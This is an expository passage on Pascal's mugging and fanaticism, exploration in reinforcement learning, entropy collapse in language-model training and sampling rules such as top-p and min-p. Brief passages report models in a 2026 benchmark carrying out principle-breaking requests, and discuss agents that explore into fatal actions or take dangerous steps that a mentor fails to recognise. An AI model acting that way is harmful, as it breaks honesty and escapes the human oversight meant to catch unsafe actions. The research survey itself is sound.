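The proof generalises the devil's offers, starting with a sure payoff. Unless the theory is timid, some larger payoff can always compensate for a slight reduction in probability. Repeating this step finitely many times can reduce the probability to any positive level. If the ranking is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Maximising expected utility is reckless if the utility function is unbounded, but timid if it is bounded, as is tail discounting. A penalty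 on the mugger's claims doesn't affect this argument, because the devil's tickets have known probabilities.

Beckstead and Thomas find all three options troubling. A defender of timidity might say that even a slight reduction in the chance of an enormous benefit is a serious loss. They answer with an example that starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the prize is changed so that it saves 10,000 people in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%. This seems much better, since the most it can lose is one life. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and takes one more life from the smaller one. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and otherwise nobody is saved. Each step looks like an improvement, but a timid theory has to reject the overall change in some cases like this.

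Recklessness has its own problems once infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given modest assumptions, a reckless theory ranks any probability of an infinite good above any guaranteed finite one. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that agents who accepted this would spend all their effort looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if these differences always cancelled exactly. Such an agent might well refuse to pay the mugger because it would rather spend the five dollars on a more promising source of infinite value.

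### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts a version of recklessness that he calls *fanaticism*, the view that for any probability above zero and any modest guaranteed value, there is some finite value so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the guarantee. In his main example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria. The second studies computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. A fanatic gives to the second charity, even if the chance is one in 10^100.

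Many people consider this verdict absurd enough to refute fanaticism. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason not to ignore 1% risks, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of one in 10^100. People who misjudge a 1% risk might still be right to be reluctant to act on a chance that small.

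Wilkinson also replies to Monton's point that a person lives only once. Many people make moral decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their low-probability gambles will eventually succeed. This reply is persuasive for risks that people take often and independently. It is less persuasive for a chance of one in 10^100, because humanity would have to take such a gamble on the order of 10^100 times before it was likely to succeed once.

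Wilkinson's positive case for fanaticism doesn't assume that agents should maximise expected value. His first argument resembles the one about the devil's tickets and relies on a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs, which says that some fixed proportional reduction in probability, however slight, can always be offset by a large enough increase in value. Together with transitivity, this implies fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that rejecting the principle has only minor drawbacks, so his case doesn't depend on it.

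He considers other consequences of rejecting fanaticism more serious. Some anti-fanatical rankings are so sensitive to probability that they place an astronomical value at one probability below a minuscule value at a barely higher one. Others make today's choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. These violate Background Independence, which a *Summary* of the paper states as follows. If one gamble is at least as good as another, adding the same unaffected events to both shouldn't change that. The bounded agent whose rescue could add no more than 2 violates this principle because the value that already existed determined how much good the rescue could do.

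Other philosophers have challenged this last argument, and Wilkinson defends its premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality. Still, an agent could accept all these arguments and refuse the mugger. Fanaticism is the view that, at a given probability, some payoff would be large enough to justify a gamble. It doesn't imply what probability the agent should give to a stranger's promise, or that this probability should stay the same as the promised payoff grows.

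### Muggers and honest long shots

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Jeffrey Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a gang who ask each victim how likely the gang is to be honest and base their offer on the answer. He distinguishes such muggers from people who do their best to estimate the benefits of a speculative project. Both may present a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but only the mugger chooses the payoff after learning what will make the victim pay.

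An agent can use the size of the claimed payoff as evidence of whether the claimant is honest. Suppose the agent's probability floor is one in a billion, the cost is 5, and a stranger claims a payoff of 6 billion, just above the 5 billion needed to justify paying. If one truthful claimant in 1,000 would name that figure, while every liar who knew the floor would name it, the claim makes the stranger's honesty about 1,000 times less likely. The probability should fall from one in a billion to about one in a trillion, and the expected value from 6 to 0.006. A fixed floor prevents this update and makes the agent pay. Without the floor, a larger figure helps the mugger only if truthful claimants would name it often enough that the probability falls by a smaller factor than the payoff rises.

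An engineer might study a reactor design and find a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of 6 billion. Nobody would have chosen those numbers to exploit the floor, and other engineers could check them. Spending 5 on a safety test could be reasonable, since the expected loss would be 6. But the floor would distort the decision here too if the engineer's estimate were one in 10^15. Raising the estimate to the floor of one in a billion would increase the expected loss a million times, from 0.000006 to 6, without any new information about the reactor.

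Even careful estimates of tiny probabilities are likely to be wrong. Russell considers an agent whose errors are as likely to make a probability ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors don't cancel in an expected-value calculation, because the average of 10^−14, 10^−15 and 10^−16 is about 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the middle figure. In one of Russell's models, an agent that expects such errors should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, so it should reject an offer that seems to return 100 times its cost but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times its cost.

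The same correction can raise an estimate that is surprisingly low. In that model, the agent expects probabilities around 10^−16, so an estimate of 10^−20 is probably too low and should rise by a factor of about 1,500. Russell's Pascal ends up planning to refuse muggers who seem especially honest and accept offers from those who seem especially dishonest. Allowing for errors therefore changes how much a mugger has to promise but doesn't remove the problem.

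A mugger can also use figures from real research. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Pascal checks published estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, about 10 quadrillion people could exist in the future. Pascal can't dismiss these stakes as magic, but he still needs evidence that giving this mugger his money would affect whether those people exist.

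Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, distinguishes the mugger's argument from the argument for protecting humanity's long-term future. He thinks there are good arguments that paying the mugger doesn't have the higher expected utility. If so, refusing to pay gives no reason to reject the argument for protecting the long-term future. An agent should therefore ask what evidence connects its action to the payoff, even when everyone agrees that the payoff could be enormous.

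### How language models respond

Among recent tests of language models, the closest to a Pascal's mugging uses the St Petersburg game, which people typically offer only a small amount to play even though its expected value is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the game, varying the rules, telling some models to reason as a human would, and comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions.

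When the researchers limited the length of the game or allowed repeated play, many models' answers moved towards the exact mathematical limits. For example, if a casino pays nothing after 20 tosses, the game's expected value is $20. Changing the player's wealth or occupation often had weak or inconsistent effects on the answers, even though wealth affects how much a person can afford to risk. So similar answers from a person and a model may have different causes.

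The game has known odds and no claimant with a reason to lie, so it doesn't test whether a model would believe a mugger. But a model that correctly calculates the expected value of a finite gamble could still accept the offer from Bostrom's mugger if it assigned a fixed probability to the mugger's promise.

A model that treats some rules as firm may be harder to persuade with large stakes. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a 2026 benchmark of ethical dilemmas in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle, such as a duty not to lie. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the frontier models and carried out requests that others refused. The benchmark didn't test claims of astronomical stakes. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than people usually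 expect of one another, so a mugger who wanted Claude to lie would have to overcome those standards as well as the improbability of the claim.

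## Exploration: a minimum rate of trying each action

An agent can give a possibility a positive probability and still never find out whether it is real. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather regardless of what it predicted, but a robot can learn what steaming does to a floor only by steaming one. Designers therefore often set a minimum rate for trying each action, as well as a minimum probability for each possibility, so that the agent keeps trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows.

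### The dogmatic prior

The agent described earlier that sits still because it expects punishment for moving is one case of a general result. Leike and Hutter showed that a *dogmatic prior* can hold a Bayesian agent to any policy π that a program can compute. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the construction has six steps:

1. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which gives every computable environment a positive weight.
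2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and pays zero reward forever once the agent deviates.
3. Combine the two into a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight.
4. While the agent follows π, both parts give every observation the same probability. The odds between them stay at 1 to ε, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
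5. After a deviation, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
6. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from it.

Leike (2016) works out how badly such an agent can do in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The agent then earns a third of the maximum, less than it would by guessing at random. If it cared only about its next reward, it would predict well, because a threat about later rewards would not affect it.

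In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran a small version of this on a grid of squares. The agent started in a corner, and its prior gave a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps. The agent would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap, and it lost 1 point a step by waiting. The grid had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation.

Nobody would choose these priors on purpose, but a Bayesian agent can also stop exploring under a reasonable prior. The researcher Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect". *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability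 of 50% to "forever" and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with earlier ones more likely. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward received one step sooner.

At the first step, trying the second button once and then choosing based on the result is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first. But if the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent returns to the first button permanently. If the second button started giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent would never find out. Its choice is still correct given its own probabilities, because it expects to lose more reward by searching than it would gain.

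### Epsilon-greedy choice

Epsilon-greedy choice makes the agent explore whether or not it expects to gain by it. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks one of its K actions at random. The probabilities are:

P(best-looking action) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(any other action) = ε/K

With ten actions and ε = 0.05, the agent takes the action it rates highest 95.5% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. It tries each of the others once every 200 steps on average, but the chance that a particular one goes untried for 200 steps is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The agent needs 919 steps for a 99% chance of trying that action at least once. One try may also mislead, since estimates based on few tries are noisy.

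With two methods and ε = 0.05, the robot that always scrubbed floors because it underestimated steaming would at first steam 2.5% of them. After about 40 jobs on average, it would discover that steaming returns 10. Even if it averaged this result with its old estimate of 4, it would get 7, more than the 5 that scrubbing returns, and would switch. It would then still scrub 2.5% of floors for no benefit, losing 5 each time. That adds up to about 1,250 over 10,000 jobs, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate indefinitely.

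A common remedy is to reduce ε over time. The table gives the expected number of random choices under three schedules, where t is the step number.

| Steps | ε = 0.05 throughout | ε = 1/t | ε = 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 14.4 | 1.6 |

Under the 1/t schedule, the robot would lose at most about 24 to needless scrubbing over 10,000 jobs. The number of random choices still grows without limit, so in the long run the robot tries every method repeatedly. Under 1/t², it makes only 0.64 random choices on average after the first step, so it may never steam a floor. Even under 1/t, the robot has a 0.6% chance of not having steamed a single floor after 10,000 jobs.

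Cohen and colleagues point out that decaying ε as 1/t can also fail if opportunities to learn about something in the environment become ever rarer. Suppose a door is unlocked only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If an agent has not tried the door by step 1,000, the probability that it will make a random choice at any of the remaining opportunities is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + …, or about 0.2%. An agent with a fixed ε would get through eventually. A fixed ε is also better when old results go out of date, much as the sharing step is for beliefs about a changing world.

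### Plans of many steps

A minimum probability for each action sets almost no minimum for a plan. Suppose a reward lies behind 20 particular actions in a row, none of which the agent currently prefers. With ten actions and ε = 0.05, the chance of taking all 20 by accident is:

0.005^20 ≈ 10^−46

Raising ε to 1, so that the agent always acts at random, would raise the chance only to 10^−20. If the agent already prefers the right action at 18 of the 20 steps, the chance is much higher, at 0.955^18 × 0.005², or about one in 90,000. Epsilon-greedy agents are therefore reasonably good at finding small improvements to what they already do, but very unlikely to find a long plan that is rewarded only at the end.

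Aslanides tested an epsilon-greedy agent on a 10 × 10 maze with one reward dispenser in a far corner. The agent lost 1 point per move and received 100 points on 75% of the steps it spent at the dispenser. With ε = 0.05, it rarely found the dispenser within 200 steps, and its average reward was still negative at the end. It failed partly because it explored poorly and partly because it confused squares that looked alike.

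### Thompson sampling and information gain

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. If a hypothesis with a probability of 1% implies that a certain 20-step plan is best, the agent carries out the entire plan in about one draw out of 100. A small weight on the hypothesis therefore sets a minimum rate for trying the whole plan. If the agent instead put a small weight on each action, it would almost never complete the plan, because it would have to pick all 20 steps by chance.

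Leike proved that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class it considers. The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and learning about the plan that is best in it. If a false hypothesis overestimates the value of a plan, the agent draws that hypothesis, tries the plan and finds that it does worse than predicted.

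Thompson sampling can waste many rounds on unlikely options, as another of Leike's examples shows. A gambler faces 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999. One of the other 100 always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the gambler doesn't know which. An agent that maximises expected reward plays the first machine and, over 100 rounds, earns 0.1 less than an agent that knew the best machine from the start. A Thompson sampler acts each round as if it knew which machine was best, so it tries about 50 machines before finding the right one and loses about 50.

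In Aslanides's maze, Thompson sampling did better than epsilon-greedy choice but worse than a Bayesian agent maximising expected reward. In 50 runs, the Thompson sampling agent never found the dispenser within 50 steps. It would pick a square, walk there and wait until the next draw, although four steps without a reward are enough to be more than 99% sure that a square has no dispenser.

Another approach is to explore where the agent expects to learn the most. The usual measure of *information gain* is the relative entropy between the agent's probabilities after and before an observation:

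IG = Σ w(ν | after) × log [ w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ]

An agent can predict how far its beliefs are likely to move, though not in which direction. The agent BayesExp explores in bursts, starting one whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Another agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so both agents explore less and less without a time-based schedule.

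An exploring agent should seek information, not unpredictability. Aslanides put a square that emitted random readings next to where three agents started. The two that sought observations to which they assigned low probability stopped exploring and watched the noise for the rest of the run. The third sought information gain and explored normally, because random readings would not change its beliefs. In an ordinary maze, this third agent visited 98.8% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, against 86.9% and 72.7% for the other two.

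Thompson sampling would also free an agent from a dogmatic prior. At ε = 0.01, the ordinary hypotheses have a combined probability of about 1%, so the agent would act on one of them in about one draw in 100. If that hypothesis recommended moving, the agent would move, and any reward it then received would refute the threat. But if the threat were real, the agent would lose every later reward by moving.

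### When mistakes can't be undone

A minimum rate of trying each action also applies to fatal actions. If one of a robot's ten actions destroys it, and the robot takes each action at least 0.5% of the time, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is at most 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%.

Better exploration can't always avoid this. In an example that Leike takes from Hutter, the first action determines all later rewards. In one world, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. Compared with the better action, over m steps, α loses m in the first world and β loses m in the second. Choosing at random loses m/2 on average in both. No exploration rule does well in both worlds, because the agent learns which world it is in only after making a choice it can't undo.

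Much of reinforcement learning excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike uses a related condition, *recoverability*, under which early mistakes matter less and less over time. With that condition and a suitable discount on later rewards, an asymptotically optimal agent's regret per step falls to zero.

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens without such an assumption. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help. They proved that if the true environment of such an agent contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions has a value approaching the maximum, then with probability 1 every event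 either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event becomes *inaccessible* if, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. The proof has two parts. The first shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that some situation keeps recurring and the agent carries out a certain plan in it only n times.
2. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one until the plan has run n + 1 times, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
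3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both.
4. In the second environment it passes up the maximum reward again and again, so its value does not converge to the best achievable, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly asymptotically optimal.
5. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.

The second part is that a small risk, repeated often enough, becomes a near certainty. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of causing an event each time, the chance that the event has still not happened after 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great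 deal of ability before it could no longer harm itself. A chess program, which has no means of destroying itself, would not count as incapacitated.

The theorem doesn't set a time by which the disaster must happen, so it doesn't rule out a long and useful life first. It also depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including the strange one in which repeating a foolish act once more brings bliss. An agent designed for a narrower class of environments need not try everything. But rejecting the assumption about heaven doesn't help much, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything whether or not it holds.

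One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. A Bayesian agent makes the same choice when it stops exploring because another try isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. When a try can be fatal, the good enough effect looks more like prudence than the defect it seemed to be in the two-button example, where a try had almost no downside.

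### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' design, Mentee, never experiments by itself. It either takes the action with the highest expected reward or hands control to a mentor, who might be a human. These handovers can last for different numbers of steps, and they are more likely when Mentee expects to learn more per step about the environment and the mentor's policy.

Cohen and colleagues study an agent that gives little weight to rewards beyond a bounded horizon. They prove that its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and can't gain information forever. They also prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

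The tests of Mentee used 10 × 10 grids where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also scored higher than its mentor, and handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

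This moves the requirement of a positive weight to Mentee's prior, which must include the mentor's actual policy, and to the mentor, who must be willing to try whatever is worth learning. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work by Kosoy on a simpler setting, in which an agent takes an action only after seeing the mentor take it in the same state. If the mentor never uses the steamer, such an agent will never steam a floor. Its total regret is finite if the mentor always has a positive probability of choosing the best action.

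Even with a careful mentor, the agent, Mentee, can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs about an unfamiliar situation are wrong. Cohen and colleagues think a mentor able to recognise and block each dangerous action as it came up would be a better solution. But they expect that in complex environments people will avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and so could fail to recognise one that an agent was about to carry out.

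### How language models stop exploring

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model normally explores by sampling several answers to each problem, with no separate ε. Researchers measure how much variety remains with the *entropy* of the model's choice of next token:

H = −Σ p_i × ln p_i

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.056 when the split is 99% to 1%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes *entropy collapse* as a large drop in entropy during training, to a very low level, with probability concentrated on a few tokens. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), studies of the usual training methods consistently report it. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) finds that while performance is rising, entropy falls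 mainly because training makes wrong answers less likely. Once performance levels off, the changes are concentrated in a small set of tokens connected with formal reasoning, where the model is still uncertain.

A widely used method called GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group:

A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every R equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts fails all eight times in 92% of groups, and at one success in 1,000 this rises to 99%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems for which a model most needs new ways of reasoning therefore give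 it no signal.

Even when a rare solution comes up, its probability grows slowly, because GRPO limits how much one round of training can raise it. Suppose the limit is a factor of 1.2. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% and needs 22 rounds to pass 50%. A modification called *clip-higher* raises this limit. With a limit of 1.3, the 1% token would need 15 rounds.

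### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions that had been through this kind of training. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

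Both can happen at once. Suppose, for example, that training raises the success rate on problem A from 20% to 90% and lowers the rate on problem B from 2% to 0.01%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The solution to B still has a positive probability after training, but 256 attempts have only a 2.5% chance of finding it.

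A model given hundreds of attempts might also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. Among the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model answered 25 correctly, and at least one attempt had valid reasoning for 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. They also used programming problems, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

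Yue and colleagues' sampling method may have exaggerated the loss. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If training raises one token from 90% to 96%, the alternatives can no longer be sampled, even though the model still gives them a combined 4%. The same rule applied to the base models, but it removes more alternatives when a model's probabilities are concentrated. They did examine other temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more or less random.

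Token probabilities also suggest that training mostly selects among tokens the base model already gave a reasonable probability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in an answer where a trained model's predictions differed most from the base model's. The trained model's top choice there was rarely a token the base model had given a very low probability. Clip-higher made such tokens the top choice substantially more often, though still rarely. According to the paper, even a few of these changes could matter a great deal for reasoning.

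*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues instead that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model past the base model's limits, though it accepts that standard training has no effective way to do this. It proposes testing whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts.

The two positions are closer than they look. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods then in use, on open models, and suggested larger-scale training and longer interaction with an environment as possible improvements. They also found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning. A teacher or a curriculum gives a language model experience that its own choices would almost never produce, roughly as the mentor does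 for Mentee.

### Keeping rare solutions alive

The oldest countermeasure is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. This works in many simpler settings, but language models choose among a very large number of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that plain GRPO collapsed, while adding an entropy-maximising term made entropy explode and destabilised the policy. In the experiments of *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, a model trained with an entropy bonus collapsed sooner than one trained without it. The bonus raised the probability of words such as "cost" and "fine" where they had no connection with the problem. Like the agents that watched the random square, the model was rewarded for unpredictability whether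 or not it learned anything from it.

That paper's own method, Lp-Reg, protects useful rare tokens such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". It applies a penalty only when a token meets three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest in the training batch, for example in the bottom 1%.
- Its probability is more than 2% of that of the most likely token at the same position.
- It appeared in an answer that scored below its group's average, so training is about to push it down.

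The penalty grows steeply as a protected token's probability approaches zero, so it acts as a soft floor. If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, another token needs more than 1.8% to be protected. The method treats less likely tokens as noise, so it can't restore a useful token once training has pushed its probability below that threshold. A model with 32 billion parameters trained stably with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 hours of processor time. The main comparisons with other methods on this model ended at about 800 steps, so the longer run is better evidence of stability than of the size of Lp-Reg's advantage at 3,000 steps.

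Other methods also try to be selective. *PAEC* (2026) sets a lower bound on entropy only where the choice of token affects the course of the reasoning. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, estimate how much each token's update will change the model's entropy and weight the updates accordingly. Their method did better than earlier ones on six mathematics and three programming benchmarks, though they note that the reasons the earlier ones worked are not well understood. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to each token's score. The term shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so it behaves like a decaying ε without a fixed schedule.

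These methods differ in where they act, but most treat entropy as a measure of useful exploration, and recent results cast doubt on that. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that a model can keep improving without losing entropy. It also found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were worse *calibrated*, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of two sizes and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by performance.

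One reason is that average entropy mixes different kinds of variety. A model that gives equal probability to "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 0.69 at that point, but either word leads to the same proof. Average entropy also includes uncertainty about formatting and variety among wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* therefore examines how a model's correct answers are distributed over solutions that differ in meaning. It calls a narrowing of that distribution harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems when given many attempts, or does worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. By that standard, settling on "so" is harmless, but losing the only workable approach to a class of problems is harmful even if the model's average entropy barely changes.

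## How minimum probabilities amplify noise

The entropy bonus that was meant to preserve useful rare tokens also raised the probability of irrelevant ones. Any minimum probability has this weakness because it protects options that should be near zero as well as wrongly neglected ones.

### Many small floors add up

If N possibilities each have a probability of at least ε, their total probability is at least N × ε. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 tokens and gives each one at least two chances in ten million. Any single unsuitable token is very unlikely to appear, but the minimums add up to 1%. With a 1% chance of drawing an unsuitable token at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and the average number is five. Raising every minimum tenfold would make about one token in ten unsuitable.

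A designer can avoid this by fixing the sum of the floors instead of each floor. The method that projects forecasters' weights onto a minimum gives each of d forecasters a floor of α/d, so the floors always add up to α. The regret bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved for this method allows up to α of extra loss per round because of the floors, or up to 100 over 10,000 rounds if α is 0.01.

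Language models acquire their tail of small probabilities in training. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a model as a mixture:

P_model(x) = λ × P_true(x) + (1 − λ) × Q(x)

P_true is the real distribution of the next token, Q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Training uses log-loss, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that then appears, so the model learns to give every token a little probability. With λ = 0.99 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this minimum probability is the two in ten million from the example above.

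A bad draw can also spoil the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training text. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the new sequence either, so its next predictions came from the uniform distribution and the text turned into nonsense.

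### Cutting off the tail

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found this "unreliable tail" in GPT-2, then one of the strongest language models. Their remedy, *nucleus sampling* or *top-p*, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities. They compared texts by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. Human writing scored 12.4, unrestricted sampling scored 22.7, and top-p with p = 0.95 scored 13.1. Always taking the most likely token scored 1.5, and 74% of those texts got stuck in a loop.

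Top-p can also cut too much. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p with p = 0.95 cut every other token, including the surnames of other Donalds. Hewitt and colleagues proposed cutting a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the other tokens at that point. In tests on prompts that ended in a repeated phrase, one version of GPT-2 kept repeating the phrase in 47% of texts with top-p and 26% with their rule.

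Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. A high enough threshold therefore removes all noise of this kind, but it may also remove rare but suitable tokens.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a rule called *min-p*, which makes the threshold proportional to the probability of the most likely token:

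keep x if P(x) ≥ b × P(most likely token)

Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting b between 0.05 and 0.1. The rule is meant for high *temperatures*. Temperature divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, so a high one makes unlikely tokens more likely. Their example is a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something.

| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | "sunshine" |
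|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 3 | 34.4% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Temperature 3 with top-p | 38.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Temperature 3 with min-p | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increases the combined probability of all tokens outside the top six from roughly 0.1% to 46%. Top-p then has to keep many of these tokens to reach its cumulative probability threshold. Min-p with b = 0.1 sets the threshold at 3.44%, which only "light" and "sunlight" pass.

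Nguyen and colleagues reported that a model at temperature 1.5 correctly answered 18.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, the figures were 35.2% and 36.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human judges preferred min-p.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed this evidence and found that the original account of the human study had left out one of the two samplers compared with min-p, and therefore a third of the scores. Only one of 12 comparisons favoured min-p after correction for multiple testing. On GSM8K, min-p generally did no better than other samplers when each had the same number of settings to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study, in which min-p led only under conditions where scores were lower than at other settings. They also withdrew a claim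 that 54,000 code repositories used min-p.

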